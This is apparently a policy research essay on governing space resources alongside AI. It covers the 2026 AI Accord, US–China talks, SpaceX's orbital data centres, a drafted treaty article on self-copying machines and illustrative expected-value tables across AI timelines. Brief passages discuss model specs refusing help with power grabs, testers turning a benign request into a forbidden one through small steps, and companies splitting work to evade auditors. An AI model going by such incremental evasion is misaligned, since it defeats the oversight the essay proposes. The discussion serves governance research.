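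The Accord set no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

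None of the reported commitments mentions space, but one could apply to it. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the White House as saying that the controls should stop models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Satellites and mining robots are technical systems, so SpaceX could state in its January standards which spacecraft its models may operate and who must approve any change. An auditor could later check whether AI had started to direct machines that copy themselves. Somebody outside the company's management would then know about the project before it left Earth, though this wouldn't share out any resources in space.

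The Accord might also become law. Basu notes that it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving it legal force. That may not happen soon. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said at the time that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Advocates who want a sentence about space in such a law should still draft it beforehand. The first deadlines came about nine weeks after the signing, and a bill written after an AI accident could move just as fast.

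### Talks between governments

An agreement between the United States and China would cover more of the likely decision-makers, because each government could impose it on its own companies. The two countries held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither meeting dealt with space resources, and the talks had no secretariat that outsiders could send a draft to. Anyone hoping to add space to similar talks would have to go through officials from either country, or through the unofficial meetings of scholars that often precede such talks.

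The nuclear statement is still a useful precedent. It was one sentence long, addressed a danger that both leaders understood, and came six months after the Geneva talks. Neither side had to give up a weapon. A sentence on self-copying factories in space might be equally easy to accept while nobody has built one. It would also be about as hard to enforce as the nuclear statement, which gave neither country a way to inspect the other's command systems.

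The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals and publish an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all UN members, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The founding resolution limits both bodies to non-military matters and doesn't mention space. That limit would let them discuss large-scale space mining, but presumably not weapons that shoot down rockets.

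Neither body can make binding rules, and the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. The panel could still help by explaining in an annual report how AI might speed up industry beyond Earth. Governments that find the subject fanciful might take it more seriously from 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly than from a think tank. COPUOS delegates could also cite the report when asking for a review of the draft principles on space resources.

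### Company charters and rules for model behaviour

Company charters tend to make broad promises. In its 2018 charter, for example, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over human-level AI for the benefit of everyone, and to avoid uses that would unduly concentrate power. The charter doesn't mention space. A company that took most of the asteroid belt would surely be concentrating power, but it could argue that cheap metal benefits everyone.

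In 2020, researchers at Oxford proposed a more specific promise, a "windfall clause" under which an AI company would give away part of its profits once they reached a substantial fraction of the world's output. This would work badly for industry in space, because a company that used everything its asteroid factories made to build more factories could report no profit for decades while it took over the solar system. A better promise would give other people a share of the factories or solar collectors themselves, starting with the first ones.

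AI companies also write documents that describe how their models should behave, often called model specs or constitutions. These could matter a lot if AI does most of the engineering, because a company whose models refused to help would have few human engineers to replace them. Forethought wants model specs that prevent AI from helping anyone seize power illegitimately. It cites the section on "preserving important societal structures" in Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude.

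A rule like that might not cover a grab for space resources, which could be peaceful and, as Forethought notes, arguably legal. The grab wouldn't require rigging an election or threatening a judge, so a model trained to refuse blatant power grabs could mistake it for an ordinary mining project and design the robots.

Telling models to obey the law wouldn't be enough either. Forethought asks whether models should follow "dead letter" laws, which remain on the books but are no longer applied. The non-appropriation principle might be one by 2040 if governments have accepted unlimited mining. A model spec would be clearer if it described the conduct it covers. For example, it could tell models to refuse to help launch a self-copying factory beyond Earth orbit unless the government responsible for the company had approved the launch and told other countries.

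A company could delete that rule if it became inconvenient, or train a separate model without it for its own use. Outside testers would help, and Forethought proposes an independent organisation that would test models under realistic stress and compare their behaviour with their published specs. In one test, a company could ask for help with an asteroid mine and then, through a series of small requests, turn it into a self-copying factory. The testers would need access to the models the company uses internally, since those would do the work.

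AI companies' own staff might have more influence than any outsider. Forethought suggests that machine-learning researchers form a coalition and refuse, for example, to work on a government project unless its model spec rules out helping with blatant power grabs and outsiders can verify this. The coalition could add a condition about space. But Forethought expects researchers to lose most of their leverage once AI research is fully automated, which would be long before anyone mines much of the asteroid belt. They would have to win a commitment on space early and rely on others to enforce it.

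### SpaceX's double role

SpaceX is the easiest place to connect the two fields, because it launches rockets, develops frontier AI and has signed the Accord. If it were the first company to build industry in space, it wouldn't need to buy launches or rent AI from another company. It could make the most important decisions internally, and outsiders might find out only when it applied for a licence.

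The company's American regulators each deal with part of its business. The FAA licenses its launches, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses its radio links, and the AI task force discusses its models. An FAA official reviewing a payload of mining robots might not know what AI would run them, and an AI auditor examining the model might never see the payload. The government could close this gap without a new law by asking the company to give the FAA its auditor's findings on any AI that controls machinery beyond Earth orbit.

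The board committee that SpaceX aims to convene by the end of January offers another opportunity to intervene. Its directors are also responsible for the rocket business, so they could ask management whether it has plans for self-copying industry and who would approve them. They might not press management hard, because Musk held most of the shareholder votes before the company sold shares to the public in June 2026, and a founder with that much control can replace directors who displease him.

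In 2020 SpaceX asked customers of Starlink, its satellite internet service, to accept terms describing Mars as a "free planet" where no government on Earth has authority. The clause cannot override the Outer Space Treaty, whose Article VI makes the United States responsible for what SpaceX does on Mars. But it suggests that company lawyers can write space governance into a document that almost nobody reads, and an AI company could add a promise to share in the same way.

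Advocates who concentrate on SpaceX would depend on one company, and largely on one person, Elon Musk. A promise from Musk would not restrain a Chinese competitor. Forethought suggests laws to break up the concentration of power that natural monopolies in space could create. Such laws would make SpaceX less likely to decide alone, but advocates would have more companies to persuade.

### Data centres in orbit

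AI policy and space policy already overlap in practice on orbital data centres, which are satellites that carry computer chips for running AI. Solar panels power the chips and, in certain orbits, are almost always in sunlight. SpaceX applied to the FCC on 30 January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million of these satellites. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company's description of the project as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use all of its star's power.

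The public had until 6 March to comment. SpaceX answered its critics in *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), arguing that demand for AI computing was surging and that sunlight and natural cooling in orbit could help meet it. The FCC approved the project, now called Starmind, on 25 November, just under ten months after the application. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040.

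SpaceX asked for orbits up to 2,000 kilometres high and an exemption from deployment deadlines, but the FCC allowed six groups of orbits between 500 and 1,002 kilometres and set deadlines. Canales (2026) adds in *Starmind* that the agency accepted the company's plan for limiting debris only below 600 kilometres, although SpaceX intends to put nearly all the satellites higher than that. The FCC also put off deciding whether SpaceX could leave dead satellites in high orbits or in orbit around the Sun.

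Canales doubts that Starmind will get beyond a pilot fleet. SpaceX wants to add 100 gigawatts of computing in orbit each year and says this would take thousands of launches annually. Regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year, and Starship has reached orbit only twice. If all 145 carried Starmind satellites from the start of 2027, each rocket would need to hold nearly 80 of them to meet the 2035 deadline. That looks difficult because each satellite will measure 70 to 75 metres (Szondy 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*), though it would presumably fold up for launch.

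Cooling is another constraint. Satellites can only shed heat by radiating it, because a vacuum has no air or water to carry it away. A panel at 60°C radiates at most about 700 watts per square metre from each side. A satellite using 100 kilowatts would need around 70 square metres of two-sided radiator, and more if sunlight warmed it. A hundred gigawatts would need about 70 square kilometres, which is physically possible but adds to the mass that must be launched.

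Canales reviewed four independent cost models, which estimate that computing in orbit costs roughly 1.5 to more than 3 times as much as on the ground. Canales once worked for Viasat, a satellite company that petitioned against Starmind, though the launch figures come from SpaceX and its regulators. The comparison assumes that a company can build on the ground. Szondy describes orbital data centres as a way around physical and regulatory limits on Earth, and a company that couldn't get a site or a grid connection might pay three times as much to have computers running sooner.

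Even if SpaceX succeeds, launching data centres from Earth won't capture much of the Sun's energy. At its target rate of 100 gigawatts a year, SpaceX would take nearly four million billion years to match the Sun's output. Only self-copying industry could do so in a useful time. But orbital data centres could give a company money, experience running large AI-controlled fleets, and a reason to make solar panels in space. They would also complicate the trigger clauses discussed earlier. One would take effect at 1% of humanity's current power use, or 200 gigawatts, which SpaceX would reach after two years at its target rate without having mined anything.

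### Which country's AI rules apply in orbit

Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a satellite has jurisdiction over it. If the United States registers a Starmind satellite, American law applies to it even when it passes over Paris. If several countries took part in the launch, they agree which one will register it. A company could therefore look for a partner country with weak AI rules to register its satellite, much as shipowners register ships in Panama. American authorities could still regulate an American company that did this, because Article VI requires the United States to supervise its companies in space.

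Many AI rules apply based on who the customer or developer is, so they would work the same way in orbit. The EU's AI Act covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever their computers are. It would apply if SpaceX sold French customers a model that ran on a satellite. It would have much less effect on a model that SpaceX trained in orbit and used only to design its own robots.

Inspection is harder in orbit. A treaty limiting AI might let foreign inspectors visit large data centres or monitor how much electricity the centres draw from the grid, but nobody can easily visit a satellite. Enforcing the treaty by force would also be riskier, because destroying thousands of satellites would scatter debris through orbits that every country uses.

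On the other hand, satellites are hard to hide. Observers can count them with telescopes, and the area of their solar panels limits how much computing they can do, whereas a country might conceal a data centre under a mountain. China could probably estimate the capacity of an American orbital fleet better than that of a secret American laboratory, but it couldn't tell what the chips were working on.

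The FCC already requires SpaceX to report twice a year on how many satellites it has deployed and removed, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*. The agency could also require the company to report how much power the satellites collect, which would give legislators a figure on which to base a trigger clause. It will have further chances to add this requirement, since Smith reports that nine companies plan orbital data centres and that, of the five American ones, only SpaceX has approval so far. Under short timelines, though, SpaceX's first launch deadline may come too late to matter. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, that could be three years before the company has to launch any satellites.

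### Space in a US–China bargain

On the Forethought podcast, Parrack and Davidson discuss why space could shape a "grand bargain" between the United States and China even if the two never race for it. One likely reason is that China fears what the United States could take in space with its lead in launches, and might offer concessions on AI now to prevent that.

A single deal covering both space and AI can help when separate deals would fail. Suppose an American promise to share the asteroids would leave the United States 20 units worse off and China 40 units better off, while a Chinese limit on training powerful AI would leave China 20 units worse off and the United States 40 units better off. The United States would refuse to make the promise alone, and China would refuse to accept the limit alone, but each would gain 20 units if they agreed to both.

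The example leaves out when each side would have to keep its promise. China would limit its AI in 2030, while the United States might not have to share any asteroids until 2040. By then the United States could have a decisive advantage and no reason to share. China would therefore want something sooner, such as part-ownership of a large project. Forethought suggests promoting the idea that major infrastructure, such as huge constellations of solar collectors, should be international and collaborative. If Chinese engineers helped build and operate the first of these, the United States would find it harder to exclude them later. Congress would probably have to relax the law that keeps NASA from working with Chinese agencies.

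A bargain might also include a promise to share the benefits of AI, and the wording of that promise could matter a lot. If the United States promised 20% of "the economic benefits of advanced AI", it could later claim that this meant income from selling AI services and excluded resources that AI-controlled robots mined from asteroids. Adding the five words "including resources obtained beyond Earth" would guard against that reading.

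Forethought suggests that AI advisers might alert heads of state to the value of space resources, which affects when advocates should raise the subject. If AI advisers do this, advocates won't have to spend years convincing sceptical leaders, but they will need a proposal that officials can find quickly. Two leaders might get similar advice in the same month and start looking for a deal, or each might learn that the other was about to start building.

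### Why AI officials might not want to hear about space

AI officials already have too much to do. At the December meeting, the task force and the companies discussed auditors, internal controls, board reviews and whether recent discoveries by AI companies threatened the encryption that protects bank accounts and state secrets. The Accord was a response to what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. An official with an hour for new proposals would have good reason to spend it on models that break into computer systems, and most people who work on AI safety would probably agree.

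Advocates also risk sounding ridiculous. Someone who asks an overworked official to protect Mercury may not get a second meeting, and could make colleagues who work on more immediate problems look less serious. This risk has fallen since SpaceX told a federal agency that it wants to help humanity use the Sun's full power, because advocates can now cite a company's licence application instead of a philosopher. Starting with orbital data centres would be safer still, because officials need a policy on them anyway.

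Raising the subject too effectively could start a race, because the argument that the first country to build self-replicating industry in space might dominate all the others also gives countries a reason to build it first. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, already describes orbital data centres as a way to extend America's lead in AI. Advocates could reduce this risk by talking about inspection and accidents and leaving out estimates of how much the winner would gain.

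Advocates might also choose the wrong body. The first big American decision about AI infrastructure in space came from the FCC, whose main concern is radio interference. It ruled that harm to the environment and to astronomy was outside its jurisdiction. The reported conditions cover debris, deadlines and satellite counts, but not the AI that the satellites would run. An advocate who had spent 2026 lobbying the AI task force would have missed the FCC's month-long comment period. The eventual allocation decision could similarly fall to a general or to an agency that no AI policy expert follows.

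### A clause on space claims, from drafting to effect

Suppose a small group of researchers wants to put the following article into a future AI agreement between the United States and China:

> Until the parties agree on terms for sharing space resources, none of them will operate, or allow its companies to operate, machines beyond Earth orbit that can make more than half of their own mass. No party will recognise ownership of resources taken in breach of this article.

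The 50% limit allows ordinary mining but keeps industry dependent on Earth. A company whose machines made 50% of their own mass could turn each tonne it launched into two tonnes of equipment. At 99%, it could turn each tonne into 100, and at 100% it would never need to launch anything more. The words "beyond Earth orbit" exempt data centres like Starmind, because SpaceX would otherwise oppose the article from the start. Mass is an imperfect measure, since a factory could import only its chips and still grow very fast, but inspectors can check it by weighing equipment.

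The article belongs in an AI agreement because AI auditors could find a breach early. A company would need AI to design the machines years before launch, so auditors could ask what its models were working on. Each country could also require its companies' models to refuse such work without a permit.

The table follows the article through the earlier scenario, with transformative AI in 2030 and annual doublings. The steps are invented.

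| Date | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Researchers draft the article and show it to officials, company lawyers and Chinese scholars | Nobody has time to read it |
| 2028 | Companies in the Accord agree to tell the AI task force about any work on self-copying machines for space | SpaceX declines, and the others see no reason to go first |
| 2029 | The United States and China negotiate an AI agreement and include the article | One side gives it up in exchange for something it wants more |
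| 2030 | The agreement takes effect, and both countries pass laws to apply it | AI gives one country a decisive advantage before it signs |
| 2033 | Auditors begin checking design work on advanced robots | A company splits the work into parts that look harmless |
| 2040 | A company asks to launch a self-copying factory, and its government has to negotiate with the other one first | The stronger country withdraws or ignores the article |

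The article sets no shares, so its effect in 2040 would be on what happens if negotiations fail. Nobody could lawfully start, whereas without the article the first company to launch could keep whatever its machines took. The United States and China would both lose by waiting, which would push them towards a deal. That deal could be bad for everyone else, since the two countries could satisfy the article by dividing the solar system between themselves. The researchers should therefore ask for a further sentence that reserves a share for countries outside the agreement, although negotiators would probably drop that sentence first.

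Whether the article works depends largely on events that the researchers can't control. As a rough estimate, suppose there is a 20% chance of a US–China AI agreement before anyone divides space resources, and a 30% chance that it would include the article. Suppose also that the article has a 40% chance of still being in force when needed, and then a 60% chance of binding whoever decides. Multiplying these gives about a 1.4% chance that the article works. That might still justify a year or two of work by a few people, given how much there is to divide. The researchers could improve the 30% by drafting well and finding allies, but they could do very little about the 20%.

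They might even lower it. If asking for the article annoyed one government enough to reduce the chance of any AI agreement from 20% to 19%, the chance of an agreement that includes the article would be 5.7%. Assuming the article was as likely to last as the rest of the agreement, it would have to be worth at least a sixth as much as everything else in it to justify losing that percentage point. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone within a few years would probably refuse that trade. The researchers could avoid most of the problem by giving their draft to negotiators on both sides and telling them to drop it if anyone objected.

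## The five interventions compared under short, medium and long timelines

The article on self-copying machines, drafted for a US–China AI agreement, had about a 1.4% chance of working. Whether it is worth working on depends on what the other interventions could achieve by the same date. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, gives three cases to compare, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They expect the world of 2027 to look much like today's, with no binding international agreements on transformative AI. They see a substantial chance that China leads by 2035, and think it is about as likely to lead as the United States by 2045.

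### The four conditions with numbers

This comparison assumes that work on each intervention starts in January 2027, and that several powers negotiate a division of space resources two years after AI takes over AI research. People then have 3, 11 or 21 years to finish the work under short, medium and long timelines, respectively. Little mining could happen in the two years before the negotiation, so the powers would be dividing space resources before much had been mined.

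Δ is measured in points, on a scale from 0 (one actor takes everything) to 1,000 (everyone gets an equal share). The probabilities and point values are illustrative assumptions, with the reason for each in brackets. Where a cell has three figures, they are for 2027, 2035 and 2045.

| Intervention | Finished in time | Still in force | Reaches the decider | Δ | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
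| UN text with terms for sharing | 1% / 15% / 35% (similar talks took 8 to 21 years) | 50% (countries can withdraw or ignore it) | 30% (it binds no company directly) | 300 (it sets shares) | 0.5 / 6.8 / 15.8 |
| American law that caps what a company may take | 10% / 35% / 45% (bills can pass within a year, but companies would fight a cap) | 50% (Congress can repeal it and officials can waive it) | 75% / 65% / 40% (the US is less likely to lead later) | 100 (it leaves resources for others but sets no shares) | 3.8 / 11.4 / 9.0 |
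| Joint declarations that Article II forbids huge claims | 30% / 50% / 60% (governments need no new treaty) | 40% / 30% / 20% (mining precedents weaken the norm) | 25% (the leader must have something to lose) | 150 (weaker countries can bargain for more) | 4.5 / 5.6 / 4.5 |
| At least 15 specialists with a detailed proposal | 50% / 85% / 90% (mid-career people need a year or two) | 70% / 60% / 50% (officials may come to prefer AI advice) | 10% / 15% / 20% (contacts take years to build) | 100 (advice can improve a deal but not force one) | 3.5 / 7.7 / 9.0 |
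| Space article in a US–China AI agreement | 3% / 6% / 9% (an agreement is 10%, 20% or 30% likely, and 30% likely to include the article) | 60% (two years leave little time to withdraw) | 60% (each government can bind its own companies) | 300 (nobody may start before agreeing on terms) | 3.2 / 6.5 / 9.7 |

The third column for the American law uses MacAskill's estimates of the probability that the United States, rather than China, would win the race to advanced AI, which are 95%, 80% and 50% in the three cases. The column's figures are roughly these probabilities multiplied by 0.8, to allow for companies that escape the law.

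Here are three of the calculations in full:

- UN text, 2027: 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 300 = 0.45
- UN text, 2045: 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 300 = 15.75
- Space article, 2035: (0.2 × 0.3) × 0.6 × 0.6 × 300 = 6.48

In the 2027 case, four of the interventions score between 3.2 and 4.5, and the inputs are too rough for differences that small to be meaningful. The UN text scores far lower. It would need about a 7% chance of being ready, instead of 1%, to match even the space article.

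By 2045 the UN text ranks first, because diplomats will have had 21 years to work on it and it sets shares. But if they dropped the shares to get consensus, Δ might fall to 100 and the text's score to 5.3, which would put it next to last.

The American law has a different weakness. If China led, the cap could do harm by holding back China's main competitor. Suppose this made the outcome 20 points worse. In the 2045 case, where China leads half the time, the law's score would then fall from 9.0 to about 6.8.

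### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table is for the 2027 case only. Each of the last three columns changes one assumption.

| Intervention | Original assumptions | Ten-year gap | Seizure | One dominant actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN text | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| American law | 3.8 | 8.8 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Joint declarations | 4.5 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Specialists | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
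| Space article | 3.2 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

A ten-year gap is closer to what Binder's annual doublings imply. It moves the decision to the end of 2037, the same date as in the original 2035 case, so each intervention is as likely to finish in time as it was in that case. But each intervention must then survive ten years of upheaval instead of two, which cuts its chance of staying in force by a third. For specialists the chance falls further, from 70% to 25%, because officials would have had a decade to get used to AI advice. Better advice might also make a fair division more likely even without the interventions, which would lower every Δ. The ranking would stay the same if every Δ fell by the same proportion.

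The UN text gains most from the longer gap. In the 2035 case with a ten-year gap and the 2045 chances of finishing, it scores 10.5 and narrowly overtakes the American law, which scores 9.8. Specialists come last in both cases.

Under seizure, nobody negotiates, so a text or an adviser is less likely to have any influence. The chance of reaching the decider falls to 10% for the UN text and the declarations, and to 3% for specialists. It falls only to 40% for the space article, because auditors might find the project at the design stage. It stays at 75% for the law, because a company needs a licence before it launches. The law ranks first and the article second in all three timeline cases. This ranking depends on officials refusing the licence, which a government racing China might not do.

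If one actor dominates, foreign governments can't enforce anything. The chance of reaching whoever makes the decisions drops to 5% for the UN text and the declarations, 10% for the article, and 30% for the law, which domestic courts might still apply. It stays at 10% for specialists, because an adviser inside the leading government doesn't need foreign support. Specialists rank first in all three cases, and the law ranks second.

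*3 stages of competition for the long term future* gives some support for this. Stone thinks having a plan ready could be very valuable if one actor takes over the world but is open to advice. If that actor wants no advice, the specialists would be useless too.

This variation deserves a lot of weight. MacAskill puts the chance that some country gains a decisive advantage at 90% in the 2027 case, 75% in the 2035 case and 60% in the 2045 case. Taylor's figures for the United States and China add up to 95%, 85% and 85%. If we average the results for one dominant actor and for several powers, weighted by MacAskill's odds, specialists come first in every case. They score 3.5 against 1.7 for the law in 2027, 7.7 against 6.3 for the law in 2035, and 9.0 against 7.9 for the UN text in 2045. But these odds aren't specific to the two years after automation, so governments might divide space resources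 before anyone dominates.

The leader in AI might also not be the one who decides the outcome. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* (Forethought) discusses whether an authoritarian country could lose the AI race and still win the industrial one. If that happened, any intervention aimed only at American AI companies would be less effective, though the space article would still cover China.

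Two results hold up fairly well. The UN text is last in the 2027 case unless the gap is long, and the American law is first or second in every variation of the 2027 and 2035 cases. But the second result depends on Congress. If a cap had only a 3% chance of passing by 2029, the law would score 1.1 under the original assumptions, ahead of only the UN text. Toby Ord argues in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that a US–China treaty on superintelligence is possible. Doubling the chance of an AI agreement would double the article's score and put it first in both cases.

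### Combining interventions

An unfinished UN text scores nothing in the table, although its wording could still be useful elsewhere. For example, a specialist who helped draft principles in COPUOS might later advise the American team negotiating with China on AI. The specialist could offer a paragraph that both governments' lawyers have already read, and say which words China objected to.

Suppose this combination raised the chance of including the space article from 30% to 50% when specialists are in place. In the 2035 case, they are in place 85% of the time, so the average chance of inclusion would be 0.85 × 50% + 0.15 × 30% = 47%. The article's score would rise from 6.5 to 10.2, even if COPUOS never adopted anything. In the 2027 case, where specialists are in place only half the time, it would rise from 3.2 to 4.3. The specialists could still advise on other decisions if no AI agreement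 came.

Other pairs work similarly. An American law with a trigger clause depends on someone noticing that the threshold has been reached, and an AI auditor who sees design work on self-copying machines could notice years before a statistician. A joint declaration on Article II would help the law's supporters in Congress, who could argue that the cap merely applies a treaty the United States has already joined.

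But a combination is worse than a single effort if every part has to succeed. If two independent plans each have a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 9.75%, and the chance that both work is 0.25%. The specialist's paragraph is useful because it can go into a treaty, a statute or a company's rules without having to pass through all of them in order.

### Where work has the most leverage

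Almost every intervention scores higher in the later cases, which raises the question of which timeline to plan for. Forethought's research note separates how likely a timeline is from how much a given strategy would achieve if that timeline were right. MacAskill and Taylor call the second consideration leverage.

They also distinguish two ways to improve the long-term future. One is to reduce the risk that AI takes over, which is worth more if the future without a takeover would be good. The other is to make that future better, which is worth more if a takeover is unlikely. Space governance mostly aims to do the second.

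Forethought concludes that work to prevent AI takeover probably has the most leverage if AI research is two to ten years from full automation. Work to improve the future if no takeover happens probably has the most leverage on timelines of ten years or more. The main reason is that society is more likely to avoid a takeover if it has longer to prepare. Suppose the chance of avoiding one is 70%, 80% and 90% under short, medium and long timelines. Multiplying by these chances lowers the specialists' score from 3.5 to 2.5 in 2027 and from 9.0 to 8.1 in 2045. Their 2045 score is then about 3.3 times their 2027 score, up from about 2.6 times.

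MacAskill and Taylor were unsure whether people could improve the future more on long timelines or short ones. On long timelines, people would understand the problem better and have more money, but they would probably have less influence over the companies or governments building the AI. In the table, more time helps most kinds of space governance a great deal, though this is partly because the assumed chances of finishing rise with time.

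This counts against planning only for short timelines, but crowding counts in favour of it. The table scores everyone's efforts together, while someone choosing a career cares about the difference one more person makes, which shrinks as the field grows. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community has grown by about 10–25% a year. If the number of space governance specialists grew by 15% a year, it would be 1.5 times as large after 3 years, 4.7 times after 11 and 19 times after 21. Dividing the specialists' scores by these numbers gives 2.3, 1.6 and 0.5, so one person's leverage would be highest in the 2027 case.

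That calculation probably underestimates an early member's influence on long timelines, because the first few people in a field help to create the rest of it. Someone who trained ten later specialists would deserve some credit for their work. The calculation still shows that a field can have more influence on long timelines while each of its members has less.

### Which timelines to act on

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates for transformative AI, because well-informed forecasters disagree and most are unsure themselves. Ord's median is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. He puts the chance of it arriving within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its expected value. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes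 five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

The loss should be smaller in space governance. If the allocation decision comes ten years after AI, a five-year project would almost always finish in time.

In a reply to *Broad Timelines*, one writer argues that most people should focus on short timelines anyway, and puts the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. The writer adds that work aimed at short timelines tends to transfer well to longer ones, and that the reverse is less true.

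Some space governance work done with short timelines in mind would stay useful under long ones. A mid-career lawyer who learns about AI in 2027 will still know about it in 2040, and a paragraph written for one negotiation can be reused in another. But promises from particular companies may be less useful under long timelines. Ord points out that today's leading AI companies could have lost their place by 2035, perhaps after an investment bubble bursts, and that campaigners who warned of imminent change might have lost credibility by then. Starting a diplomatic career suits longer timelines, because it achieves almost nothing if governments divide up space in 2029.

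In a rough comparison using the table, the top intervention depends on which view sets the weights. Ord's dates suggest weights of roughly 20%, 30% and 50% for the 2027, 2035 and 2045 cases, which put the UN text first with a score of 10.0 and the American law second with 8.7. The reply's forecast suggests a weight of 50% for the 2027 case. If the other two cases get 25% each, the law comes first with 7.0, and the UN text and specialists tie at 5.9. Even then, the 2027 case contributes only about a quarter of the five interventions' combined score, because it leaves so little time to achieve anything.

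Multiplier, a newsletter, weights timelines by when the most important AI decisions will be made and how much one person can affect them. It cites estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that 15% of the importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. It then triples the first figure and divides the last by three, mainly because few people are working on the problem now. After rescaling to 100%, the weights are 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

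Multiplier applies this to a student who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree and be 40% more effective in each later year until 2036. On Greenblatt's estimates alone, the degree narrowly wins, by 63 (1.4 × 45) to 60. With the adjusted weights, it loses by 60 to 87 because the student misses the period that matters most. Multiplier warns that the adjustments may be totally wrong. They are also based on decisions about AI, and decisions about space may come later. If all the weights moved four years later, none would fall during the degree, and it would win by 95 to 68.

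Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, finds the case for acting on short timelines slightly stronger overall. If timelines are short, fewer people will get the chance to work on the problem, and it is easier to predict who will matter. It is also easier to switch from short-term plans to long-term ones than the reverse. The case for acting on long timelines is that many people in the field are young and will have more influence later, and that some work can't be hurried because each step depends on the last. Delaney suggests that certain international agreements may be an example, and work at COPUOS fits that description well.

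Delaney suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile, the date by which you think there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. That is around 2033 on Ord's forecast and 2029 on the one in the reply. For space governance, the later date seems more sensible, because the work needs more time and the decision will probably come after AI arrives. Delaney also thinks people should specialise, with those already in key government posts or at leading AI companies focusing on very short timelines and school students on longer ones.

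Another commenter on Ord's essay had seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than AI alignment on short timelines. The commenter's best answer was to pause AI. Delaying space expansion would also help. In the table, the combined score rises from about 15 to 38 between the 2027 and 2035 cases. But 80,000 Hours warns that serious delays in space can require more international agreement than is feasible, and suggests deciding in advance how to allocate property and resolve disputes.

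### What a funder, a lawyer and a diplomat could do

A funder could start with mid-career specialists, who score best if one actor is likely to dominate. If a specialist costs $150,000 a year, ten would cost $1.5 million a year. Paying some of them to draft American licence conditions and a space article would also cover the seizure case. Forethought expects skilled people to be scarcer than money on short timelines, so a large funder would struggle to make good use of much more than $1.5 million a year and could save the rest. Forethought also suggests that money might later buy the labour of many AI researchers at once.

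Dividing the budget among the five interventions according to their expected effect would be better than splitting it equally. An equal split would protect the funder from regret, but Ord considers it a mistake to choose a plan for that reason. It would also be better to change the plan if AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027.

A space lawyer could spend a year learning about AI, then draft a rule on self-copying machines in three forms: an American licence condition, an article for an AI treaty and a sentence for the COPUOS principles. Forethought also recommends explaining the case for expecting an intelligence explosion to other space law experts. An established lawyer could do that at conferences within months, whereas a student would first have to build credibility.

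A diplomat at COPUOS should probably stay there while members finish the principles, and push for a review once mining passes a stated size. The diplomat should also give the draft to colleagues who handle AI before COPUOS adopts it. In the comments on *Space governance problem profile*, Jackson Wagner suggests that agreements on anti-satellite weapons could begin between two countries and expand to the rest of the world. An article on self-copying machines could also begin with two countries and expand if its text let others join. Diplomats from countries outside the US–China talks could ask for that text now, and their governments could declare that Article II already forbids taking most of the asteroid belt.
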